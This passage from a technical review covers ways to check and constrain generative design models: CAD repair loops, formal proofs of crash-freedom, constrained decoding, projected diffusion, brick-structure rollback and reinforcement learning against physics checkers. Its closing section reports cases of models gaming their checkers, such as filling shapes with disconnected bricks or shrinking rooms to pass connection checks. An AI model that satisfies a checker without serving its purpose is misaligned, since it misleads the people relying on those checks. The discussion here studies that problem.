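| CadFusion on Text2CAD's data | 22.4% | 1.8% | 0.06% |

Redrawing still helped a great deal, especially for CadFusion. But the shapes' average Chamfer distance barely changed, because the only test was whether the program ran.

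### Repairs by a fixed procedure

Some faults are so regular that a short program can correct them. Snapping, for example, sets nearly equal coordinates to the same value. In the earlier calculation with ten wall junctions and a typical error of 2 mm, only one plan in 15,000 met a tolerance of 1 mm at every junction. A program that closes every gap or overlap of up to 10 mm would repair all but about six plans in a million.

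The right distance limit depends on the design. A limit of 10 mm is too small to fix the 100 mm overlap in the two-room plan, but a limit of 100 mm might close a narrow duct that the architect wanted. Snapping also does not fix HouseDiffusion's overlaps, which have a median area of 1.35 square metres.

Chemists repair docked molecules with energy minimisation, which, like snapping, corrects small local errors but normally keeps the overall arrangement. Both methods change a finished output, whereas projection during sampling, covered in the next section, changes the output while it is being generated.

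### Returning the fault to the model

A language model can also revise its own work if it receives an error message or a measurement. Yan and colleagues built a loop in which a model with 8 billion parameters writes a CAD program, runs it, criticises the result and rewrites the program, for up to five rounds. They also tested versions with parts of the system removed:

| Version | Requests without a working program |
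|---|---|
| Trained on examples, one attempt | 69.0% |
| Same training, with the loop | 18.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, one attempt | 11.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, with the loop | 1.05% |

The loop clearly helps, but extra attempts without feedback would have helped too. If each attempt failed independently 69.0 per cent of the time, five attempts would leave 15.6 per cent of requests without a working program, slightly fewer than the loop left before reinforcement learning. In practice, attempts at the same request tend to succeed or fail together, so five attempts without feedback would probably have left more than 15.6 per cent. A fair test of the feedback would give the same model the same number of attempts with and without it.

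### CADSmith

*CADSmith* (Barkley, Loghmani and Barati Farimani, 2026) uses exact measurements as feedback. Claude Sonnet plans a part and writes a CadQuery program. If the program crashes, the model receives the error message and advice on common faults, and can retry up to three times.

If the program runs, the geometry kernel measures the part's outer dimensions and volume, counts its faces, edges and corners, and tests whether it is watertight. A stronger model, Claude Opus, then judges the part by comparing the request with the code, the measurements and three pictures of the part. It either accepts the part or lists what is wrong. Sonnet can revise the part up to five times. A part that is not watertight fails even if Opus accepts it.

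Barkley and colleagues tested the system on 100 descriptions, half of them of simple shapes such as boxes and cones. They compared it with a single attempt by Sonnet and with a version of the loop in which the judge saw no pictures:

| | Single attempt | Loop without pictures | Full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that run | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| Median volume shared with the reference | 81% | 96% | 96% |
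| Median Chamfer distance (mm²) | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Mean Chamfer distance (mm²) | 28.37 | 18.19 | 0.74 |

The mean distance fell much further than the median because a few single attempts had produced completely wrong shapes.

Repair cannot account for all of this improvement. The judge accepted 88 of the 100 parts without any geometric revision, and the other 12 needed about 13 revisions between them. The full system also had a planning step and the CadQuery documentation, which the single attempt lacked.

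The two versions of the loop differ only in whether they use pictures, so comparing them is cleaner. Among the 25 complex parts, the mean distance was 49.68 without pictures and 1.42 with them, although one or two bad parts could account for most of that gap. Pictures can help because different shapes can share the same measurements. For instance, a plate with one round hole has the same volume, outer dimensions and number of faces wherever the hole is.

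The judge could accept an unusable part. In a frame for a four-rotor drone, small gaps separated the arms from the central hub, so the frame would not hold together. It passed every check on the first attempt because the gaps were too small to notice in the pictures, and it shared 98.5 per cent of its volume with the reference. Counting the separate solids would probably have exposed the fault.

### Drift from the request

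A repair can fix a violation but move the design away from what the client wanted. In the two-room plan, removing the overlap takes 0.3 square metres from one room or the other. If the client insisted on rooms of 12 and 12.3 square metres, no repair would work, because the building has only 24 square metres.

A repair program should report such a conflict instead of quietly dropping a requirement. *Generative Design with Real-time Physics Explainability* says that systems that design parts from performance targets should likewise point out conflicts between the targets and the user's other constraints, and should refuse physically impossible requests, such as a wing section with negative drag.

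Repairs can also satisfy a check by removing whatever it tests, as many of GenProg's patches did by deleting code. Fixing one violation can cause another, as when moving a wall leaves a bedroom too narrow. The developer therefore needs to rerun every check after each repair, including those that compare the design with the original request.

### Rule checks for buildings

Software that checks building designs against written rules is older than today's generative models. In a 2009 survey, Charles Eastman and colleagues divided the work into four stages: translating the rule into logic, preparing the building model, running the check and reporting the result.

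Suppose a building code requires windows with a glass area of at least 8 per cent of the floor area. Room A, with a floor area of 12 square metres, then needs at least 0.96 square metres of glass. To check this, a program needs information on whether the rule applies to the room, which windows belong to it and how much of each window is glass. If any of this is missing, the program should report the result as undecided, because counting the room as a pass would hide the missing information.

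The language-model tool for writing checking scripts, described in the section on floor plans, speeds up the translation stage. But a mistranslation does more damage than a single bad design. If a script counts window frames as glass, it gives the wrong glass area for every building it checks.

### Simulation

For requirements on strength or airflow, the checker has to calculate how the design behaves. *Generative Design with Real-time Physics Explainability* proposes two levels of simulation. While a designer explores options, a neural network trained on earlier results predicts the airflow or stresses in real time. A conventional simulation then validates the final design, and its result can become new training data. The conventional simulation is necessary because the network may be wrong about designs unlike those it trained on.

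Simulations are usually slow, so it pays to run cheap checks first. Suppose that generating a part takes 10 seconds, a geometry check 1 second and a simulation 270 seconds. A quarter of the parts pass the geometry check, and half of those pass the simulation, so one part in eight is acceptable. Simulating every part would take (10 + 270)/0.125 = 2,240 seconds per acceptable part. Simulating only the parts with valid geometry takes

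(10 + 1 + 0.25 · 270)/0.125 = 628 seconds.

A simulation covers only the loads and materials that someone enters. A bracket that holds a weight from above in the simulation may still bend when somebody pulls it sideways.

### Proofs that cover every input

A formal proof, unlike a test, can cover every input to a program. The programmer states the requirement as a theorem, and a person or a model writes a proof. A small program called a proof checker then verifies every step.

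Take the faulty function `shared_area` from the section on code. The theorem would be that, for any two rooms, the function returns the area of floor inside both. The proof has to deal with three cases:

- Neither the width nor the depth is negative. Their product is the correct area.
- Exactly one of them is negative. Their product is negative or zero, so the function returns zero, which is correct.
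- Both are negative. Their product is positive, but the correct area is zero.

The third case makes the theorem false, so the proof cannot be completed. Attempting the proof exposes the fault even if nobody thought to test rooms that are apart in both directions. Once the programmer corrects the function, all three cases work. This argument assumes exact arithmetic, so a proof about the real program would also have to account for rounding.

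Language models suit writing proofs because their mistakes do little harm. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. This is the same generate-and-discard method, but with a checker that almost never passes a faulty proof.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest use of this method so far. Working with Theorem, a formal verification company, Anthropic had its model Claude prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzz-tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes.

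The project turned existing fuzz tests into theorems. A fuzz test has an entry point that accepts any string of bytes and passes it to the library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs for 239 entry points, each covering every input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. Each theorem guarantees that the program exits normally, without crashing, making a memory error or violating an assertion, which is a condition the programmers wrote into the code.

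These guarantees apply only to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors, and they depend on a mathematical model of the processor and of the Linux operating system. They do not cover library functions that the chosen fuzz tests never reach.

They also do not carry over to the same library compiled for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers, because the compiler produces different instructions. That gap may narrow. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux. Like Anthropic's proofs, it is about the compiled program, so it holds even if the compiler has errors.

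*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the length of the RISC-V proofs at about 180 million lines. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), says the proof for a program of 18,000 instructions is typically 600,000 lines long, or 33 lines per instruction. It also says Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzz testing had missed. Certain inputs could make libexpat, a library for reading XML files, write data past the end of the memory set aside for it.

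The usual point of comparison is seL4, an operating-system kernel that experts verified largely by hand. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. The comparison shows that proofs now take much less effort to write, but most of the new ones only rule out crashes and similar failures, whereas the seL4 proof establishes that the kernel does what its specification requires. OpenNET mentions one stronger result, in which Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a widely used compression format, follows the published standard.

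### What a proof leaves out

The original `shared_area` function never crashes when it receives two properly described rooms, so a proof that it cannot crash would succeed even though the function sometimes returns the wrong area. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls this a logic bug, a fault in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. Logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

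A stronger theorem can also leave out something essential. The blog kirancodes.me examines a compression library with a proof that compressing any data under 1 GB and then decompressing it restores the original exactly. That theorem would also hold for a library that returned the data unchanged both times and never made a file smaller. It also doesn't cover damaged files, because it applies only to files that the library itself compressed.

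Sometimes a proof is about a simplified model of the program instead of the program itself. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss how an Anthropic engineer had Claude Opus 5.5 describe a software toolkit in a formal language, which led to 16 sets of corrections. They accept that the errors were real but argue that the exercise did not settle whether the toolkit is correct, because a proof covers only the model and the specification that someone wrote.

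All the checks in this section share that limit. Formal proof removes most of the doubt about whether the output meets the specification, but the specification itself may still be wrong. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technique but warns that people mean very different things when they call software "formally verified".

### What the methods cost

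Published costs come in different units, but they differ so much that a rough comparison is still possible:

| Method | Effort | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawing a floor plan | 10 to 100 candidates per request | Lara and colleagues |
| Revising a CAD part | 0.13 geometric revisions per part on average | Barkley and colleagues |
| Simulating a fall | At least 4.5 minutes per run | Faruqi and colleagues |
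| Proving one property by hand | 4 person-weeks | category.xyz |
| Proving seL4 correct by hand | 20 person-years | *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* |

CADSmith's figure is low partly because half of its test parts were simple shapes. The figure also excludes the judge's review of every part.

The proof that took four person-weeks dates from July 2025. It is about a blockchain, a shared record of transactions, and shows that any transaction the network accepts can pay its fees. The company behind the blog would now expect AI agents to do more than 95 per cent of the work, leaving about a day for a person. Tolmach and Klaus also say that writing proofs takes less effort than it used to, and that the main difficulty is now deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make.

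## Can a model be made to obey constraints while it generates or trains?

Discarding bad outputs does not change the generator, so its next output is just as likely to fail. Banad and Sharif therefore argue for enforcing constraints earlier. A penalty during training discourages violations but still allows them. A simulator that guides each step of generation pushes the output towards feasibility, and a format that can represent only feasible designs prevents violations entirely. Even then, Banad and Sharif want an independent check before anything goes into production.

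### Blocking tokens that break a rule

In constrained decoding, a program checks each token that a language model proposes. If no valid output could begin with the text so far plus that token, the program rejects the token and tries another.

Suppose a model is writing the two-room plan as text. Room A ends at 4 m, and the model has just written "B starts at". It gives the token "3" a probability of 0.6, "4" a probability of 0.3 and "wide" a probability of 0.1. A grammar that requires a number here blocks "wide". If coordinates have one digit before the decimal point, a rule that B cannot start before A ends also blocks "3". Of the three tokens, only "4" remains, so the rooms cannot overlap.

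For code, types matter more than grammar. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, cite a finding that about 94 per cent of compilation errors in generated TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, break the type rules, while only about 6 per cent are purely grammar errors. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) presents a decoder that enforces both types and grammar, which more than halved compilation errors and increased the share of programs that worked.

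Biagiola and colleagues tested the same decoder again, running each model ten times on 159 short programming problems, and got the opposite result for working programs. The figures are percentages at the lowest of three randomness settings:

| Model | Pass all tests, unconstrained | Pass all tests, constrained | Constrained runs that hit a time or length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 35.7 | 32.0 | 6.4 |
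| Gemma-2-9B | 58.4 | 50.5 | 7.6 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 70.4 | 67.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 82.3 | 72.3 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8 | 68.0 | 6.0 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 50.3 | 46.5 | 4.4 |

They attribute this to the decoder being incomplete, meaning that it rejects some valid programs, such as those in which a function refers to another defined further down. If the model would otherwise write such a program, the decoder blocks the token it would have generated next and forces it into text to which it assigns low probability. Some runs then keep generating text until they reach the limit of 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens. Such runs could account for all or nearly all of the gap for five of the models, but for only about a third of it for Qwen-2.5-32B.

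The floor-plan rule would also be incomplete in a deeper building, where B could start at 3.9 m and lie behind A.

Biagiola and colleagues reduced time-outs by 53 to 73 per cent by fine-tuning the models on programs that the decoder accepts. In their separate experiment with grammar alone, a complete decoder improved on unconstrained generation by 2.5 per cent for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54 per cent for one with 2 billion. Incomplete versions of the same decoder cut the number of correct programs by up to 97 per cent. The largest model gained least from the complete decoder, so the newer and stronger models of late 2026 may also gain little from it.

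Even a complete decoder enforces only the rules it contains. The faulty `shared_area` function from the section on code has correct grammar and consistent types, so the decoder would accept it.

### Moving a sample to the nearest feasible point

A diffusion model has no tokens to block, but a program can correct the numbers as they emerge. Christopher, Baek and Fioretto (2024), in *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models*, add a projection to every denoising step:

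xⁱ⁺¹ = P( xⁱ + γ · s(xⁱ, t) + √(2γ) · ε ).

Here xⁱ is the current sample and γ the step size. The network's output s(xⁱ, t) is the direction in which samples become more probable at noise level t, and ε is fresh random noise. Without P, this is an ordinary denoising step. P then moves the result to the nearest point of the feasible set F:

P(x) = the y in F that minimises ‖y − x‖².

In the two-room plan, let a be the right edge of room A and b the left edge of room B. F contains every pair with b ≥ a. If a denoising step produces a = 4 and b = 3.9, the nearest feasible pair is a = b = 3.95. Each edge moves by 5 cm, so the squared distance is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, compared with 0.1² = 0.01 if only B's edge moved. The next denoising step starts from the corrected pair, so the network can adjust the rest of the plan to the new wall.

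Christopher and colleagues prove that the method always yields a feasible output if F is convex, meaning that every point on a straight line between two feasible points is also feasible. The pairs with b ≥ a form a convex set. If B may lie on either side of A, the set is no longer convex, because the plan halfway between one with B on the left and one with B on the right puts B on top of A. A sample in the middle may then have two nearest feasible points, and a little noise determines which one is chosen. A numerical solver may also stop at a point that is only the best in its neighbourhood, and in a hard problem that point may be infeasible.

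Projection can still work well in practice when the problem is not convex. In one such test, a diffusion model had to draw a path around obstacles, some of which were absent from its training data. With projection, every path on both test maps avoided the obstacles. An existing diffusion planner avoided them on its first attempt in only 77.1 per cent of cases on one map and 53.3 per cent on the other. The two methods' paths were about equally long.

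Projecting only once, at the end, did not help with the paths. Another test required microscope images of a material with an exact share of pores, and correcting this share at the end visibly damaged the images. Projecting throughout met the target without this damage, but solving an optimisation problem at every step takes time. To reduce this time, Christopher and colleagues suggest starting the projections later, or starting each one from the previous solution.

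### Steering and projecting molecules

The amount of computation such corrections require can vary greatly, even among the biomolecular models discussed earlier. Boltz-2x, which is Boltz-2 with steering, follows several candidate structures at once, favours those with fewer violations and pushes their atoms in the direction that reduces violations fastest.

Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues instead use a small projection in the last 40 of 200 denoising steps. It pushes apart the atoms that overlap most between chains and corrects each ligand's bond lengths, angles, flat rings and handedness. No atom can move more than 0.45 Å in a single correction. The table shows the results for the PoseBusters complexes, counting the best of five samples:

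| Method | Valid | Ligand within 2 Å | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltz-2 | 50.0% | 62.1% | Baseline |
| Boltz-2x (steering) | 100% | 60.3% | 1.5 to 2.1 times the baseline |
| Boltz-2 with projection | 100% | 62.1% | Within 3.5% of the baseline |

The difference in accuracy is small enough to be due to chance, but the difference in computing time and memory matters to anyone who screens many molecules. For complexes with more than 10,000 atoms, steering added 11 minutes per target. It also ran out of memory on nine targets across the test sets, even with 80 GB available. Projection raised validity to 100 per cent on all five test sets, for both Boltz-2 and OpenFold-3.

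Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues also tested when to apply the projection, using 134 targets for which Boltz-2 had produced at least one invalid sample. Projecting only during the earlier, noisy steps left 2 per cent valid, because each step added far more noise than the projection had corrected. A single projection after the last step made 22 per cent valid. Repeating it raised this to 90 per cent but made the structures slightly less accurate.

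During the last 40 steps, the network's next estimate reverses about 92 per cent of each correction, and the rest accumulates. On four difficult targets, the overlap in the network's own estimates fell by 80 per cent over those steps, but rose by 12 per cent in matched runs without projection.

*Physically Valid Biomolecular Interaction Modeling with Gauss-Seidel Projection* (2025) makes the projection part of training. The Gauss-Seidel method corrects one constraint at a time, always using the most recently updated positions. The researchers fine-tune a diffusion network to work with this projection and produce a structure in only two denoising steps. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues describe the method as fast and guaranteed to produce valid structures, but less accurate. They could not test it against their own method because nobody had released the trained model.

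### Taking back unstable bricks

Some constraints apply only to a finished object. A half-built arch may collapse even if the complete one is stable, so a program that rejected every unstable stage would rule out good designs.

*Generating Physically Stable and Buildable Brick Structures from Text* (Pun, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents BrickGPT, a language model with a billion parameters that designs toy brick structures. The model writes one brick per line, giving its size and position. After each line, a program checks that the brick is in the permitted set, lies inside the workspace and does not overlap another brick. If the brick fails, the model generates a new one.

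Only when the model declares the structure complete does the program test its stability. It looks for a set of forces that keeps every brick in balance, and gives each brick the score

s = (F_T − D)/F_T,

where D is the largest friction force the brick's connections need and F_T is the most that a connection can provide. A brick scores 0 if it cannot be in balance or needs more friction than is available. The program then removes the first unstable brick and everything after it, repeats this until the remaining structure is stable, and lets the model continue from there.

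Pun and colleagues generated one structure for each of 250 descriptions and measured the effect of both checks:

| Version | No invalid bricks | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| Neither check | 37.2% | 12.8% |
| Brick-by-brick check only | 100% | 24.0% |
| Both checks | 100% | 98.8% |

All the training structures were stable, but imitation alone did not teach the model to produce stable ones. Checking each brick removed all the overlaps but left three-quarters of the structures unstable. The median structure needed two rollbacks and took 40.8 seconds to generate.

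*Prompt-to-Product* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-armed robot that builds BrickGPT's designs from real bricks. The robot may have to place the bricks in a different order from the one the model generated, because the structure must not collapse at any stage of construction.

### Letting a solver find the answer

A language model can also leave the design itself to other software. It translates the request into constraints, and a solver searches for values that satisfy them all. For example, a client wants two rooms of at least 12 and 12.3 square metres in the building 8 m wide and 3 m deep. If A runs from 0 to a and B from b to 8, the model should write

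3a ≥ 12, 3(8 − b) ≥ 12.3 and b ≥ a.

The first constraint requires a ≥ 4 and the second requires b ≤ 3.9, which together contradict the third. A solver can prove that no plan exists, whereas a model that draws the plan directly may produce one with an overlap. If the client accepts 12 square metres for B, the solver returns a = b = 4.

The weak point is the model's translation of the problem into constraints. If the model reverses the last constraint and writes b ≤ a, the solver can return a = 4 and b = 3.9, which is the original faulty plan. That answer satisfies every constraint the model wrote, so checking it against those constraints would not reveal the mistake.

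A solver can also fail on a correctly stated problem. Christopher and colleagues used a related approach in the path-planning test, in which the diffusion planner generated a path and an optimisation solver then tried to improve it. The success rates stayed at 77.1 and 53.3 per cent, the same as without the solver. Solvers that search every possibility avoid this problem, but they can take impractically long on large designs.

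### Learning from invalid examples

All the methods so far need extra software during generation. If training could teach a model the constraints, it could generate on its own.

Regenwetter and colleagues do this with negative data, which are examples of what to avoid. In an ordinary GAN, the second network learns to tell real designs from generated ones. Theirs sorts designs into three classes: valid, invalid and generated. For each class c, it learns to estimate

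f_c(x) = p_c(x) / (p_valid(x) + p_invalid(x) + p_generated(x)),

where p_c(x) is how densely the designs of class c occur around x. The generator tries to produce designs that this network takes for valid ones. An added term rewards variety, because the generator could otherwise play safe by making only a few kinds of design far from the limits.

On a simple two-dimensional problem, a GAN trained on 16,000 valid points put 11.9 per cent of its outputs in forbidden regions. With 1,000 valid and 1,000 invalid points, the rate fell to 2.0 per cent. The results on 12 engineering tasks were less impressive. The table gives the share of invalid designs for five of them. It includes an older negative-data method, which lumps invalid and generated designs together:

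| Task | Valid data only | Older method | Three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox | 0.33% | 0.02% | 0.07% |
| Welded beam | 1.74% | 0.67% | 0.53% |
| Car impact | 4.78% | 1.92% | 3.84% |
| Bicycle frame | 4.77% | 2.85% | 5.46% |
| Ship hull | 93.97% | 93.54% | 92.05% |

The older method more often had the lowest rate of invalid designs, but the new one produced more varied designs. The abstract of Regenwetter and colleagues' journal version, which covers two methods, reports four times better constraint satisfaction than earlier negative-data models, but the results on the 12 tasks do not show such an advantage. Neither method made much difference to the ship hulls, more than nine in ten of which were still invalid.

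### PhyCAD

An invalid example shows a model one way to fail, but not how close the example is to being valid. A checker can give more detailed feedback on the model's own attempts. Lara and colleagues used this kind of feedback to train a floor-plan model.

Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PhyCAD*, apply this to steel parts that must carry a load. The request describes a part's general shape, a range for each outer dimension, the load, and limits on stress, displacement and mass. The model answers with a CadQuery program. A checker runs it, tests the geometry and then carries out a finite-element analysis, which divides the part into small pieces and calculates how each one deforms. It assigns each design a level L:

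- 0: the program does not produce a valid solid.
- 1: the solid is valid but breaks a geometric requirement.
- 2: the geometry is right, but the analysis fails or the part breaks a physical limit.
- 3: the part meets every requirement.

During training, the model writes four programs for each request. Training makes a program more likely if its advantage A is positive and less likely if it is negative:

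Aᵢ = λ_L (Lᵢ − L̄) + λ_w Rᵢ.

L̄ is the average level of the four programs. Rᵢ lies between −1 and 1 and compares a design only with others at the same level. At level 2, for example, it is the average of the design's rankings for closeness to the stress, displacement and mass limits. Cui and colleagues set λ_L to 1 and λ_w to 0.25.

Suppose that the four designs reach levels 3, 2, 2 and 0, so the average is 1.75. Both level-2 designs meet the displacement and mass limits, but one exceeds the stress limit by 10 per cent and the other by 100 per cent. The better one wins the stress ranking and ties on the other two, so its R is 1/3, and the worse one's is −1/3:

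| Design | Level part | Ranking part | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets everything | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Stress 10% too high | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Stress 100% too high | 0.25 | −0.083 | 0.167 |
| No valid solid | −1.75 | 0 | −1.75 |

The ranking part can't change the order of two levels, because it shifts the difference between two designs by at most 0.5 and neighbouring levels are 1 apart. A design therefore can't make up for a broken limit by being especially light.

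Cui and colleagues tested the method on 3,373 tasks that they had kept out of training. Joint success means that a part meets all the geometric and physical requirements:

| Model | Training for this task | Valid solid | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | None | 73.82% | 7.29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 62.41% | 15.51% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 18.56% | 0.74% |
| Qwen3-4B | Fine-tuning on examples | 94.25% | 36.64% |
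| Qwen3-4B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 99.14% | 55.71% |

Qwen3-4B has only 4 billion parameters, but it was trained for this task, first on about 11,000 example programs and then by attempting requests from a pool of 62,670. All of this material came from the same collection as the test. The commercial models had no such training and received no simulation results. The comparison therefore shows how much task-specific training helps, but it doesn't show that the small model is better at engineering in general.

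The limits are also hard to meet without practice, because they are only about 10 per cent above the original part's values, while the request gives each outer dimension only to within a factor of two. A part 1.5 times too large in every direction is about 3.4 times too heavy. About half of Claude Opus 5's parts met the displacement limit and about half met the stress limit, but only 8.4 per cent met both of these and the mass limit. Many were probably strong enough but too heavy.

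The order of the levels strongly affects joint success. Cui and colleagues compared PhyCAD with a flat reward that does not use the levels, on another small model, Qwen2.5-3B. The flat reward raised the share of valid solids from 90.07 to 98.40 per cent but lowered joint success from 21.76 to 18.80 per cent. PhyCAD raised joint success to 39.49 per cent.

### Does the model learn the rule or the checker's gaps?

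The main objection to this kind of training is that a model may learn to satisfy the checker without serving the checker's purpose. The floor-plan model did this when it shrank its rooms to get the connections right. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) document a similar case in *Rollback-Free Stable Brick Structures Generation*. They trained a language model called STABLE to fill a given shape with bricks without rollback.

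Their reward has four parts. Overlaps cost up to 10 points, and matching the target shape earns up to 5. A structure without overlaps can earn up to 3 more for upper bricks that bridge at least two bricks below, and up to 2 for being connected. Xu and colleagues then repeated the training without the rewards for bridging and connection:

| Measure | Full reward | Without bridging and connection |
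|---|---|---|
| Match with the target shape (1 is perfect) | 0.907 | 0.978 |
| Structures without overlaps | 99% | 96% |
| Bricks per structure | 217 | 387 |
| Upper bricks that bridge two or more | 72% | 7% |
| Share of the structure that is connected | 97% | 46% |

The reduced reward gave the best match with the target shape but much worse structures. The model had learned to fill the shape with many 1 × 1 bricks. Eight of these fill the same space as one 2 × 4 brick and so get the same shape score, but when stacked in layers they form eight separate columns with nothing to hold them together.

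The two extra rewards closed most of this gap. But a structure that is 97 per cent connected still earns nearly the full reward, and only 49 per cent of the structures were fully connected. Partial credit has the same weakness in the CAD benchmarks.

Xu and colleagues also tested the structures with BrickGPT's force analysis, which was not part of the reward. The average stability score was 1.000, so the model had not merely learned to satisfy its four rewards. Many structures were stable without being fully connected, possibly because their separate pieces each stood on the baseplate.

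Training also saved time in this test. STABLE took 58 seconds per structure, while BrickGPT with its checks took 895. But Pun and colleagues built BrickGPT to work from short descriptions, not exact target shapes, and in their own test it took a median of 41 seconds. The unfamiliar task may therefore account for more of the difference than rollback does.

Another remedy is to change the scorer's input. *Generating Physically Sound Designs from Text and a Set of Physical Constraints* (Barber, Henry and Haile, 2026) optimises load-bearing structures for stiffness and for resemblance to a text such as "Eiffel tower". Resemblance is scored by CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text. A design can raise its CLIP score with floating decoration that carries no load, so the method deletes all material that bears practically no load before CLIP scores the picture. This removes the floating pieces.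 Barber and colleagues also printed some of their beams and bent them in a laboratory, where flaws in the simulation could not distort the results.

The 100 per cent validity from projection should be read with similar caution for molecules, because the projection enforces the same kinds of rules that the test checks. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues therefore ran other checks. Bond lengths and angles were practically unchanged overall, and the atoms were packed as well as before. None of the checks covered strain from twisted bonds.

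The most direct way to detect exploitation is to use checks that the model never trains against. The hidden tests for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's revised patches, described in the section on code, served this purpose.

PhyCAD's results lack such a check. Cui and colleagues held back 3,373 requests from training, but they graded the answers with the same checker that had provided the reward. That checker has at least one gap. It compares the 99th percentile of the stress with the limit, so a part can pass with up to 1 per cent of its volume over the limit. A sharp inner corner, where cracks often begin, can be smaller than that. Nobody has shown that the trained models exploit this gap. Cui and colleagues could find out by measuring the highest stress in each part that passed, or by applying the load from a direction not used in training.
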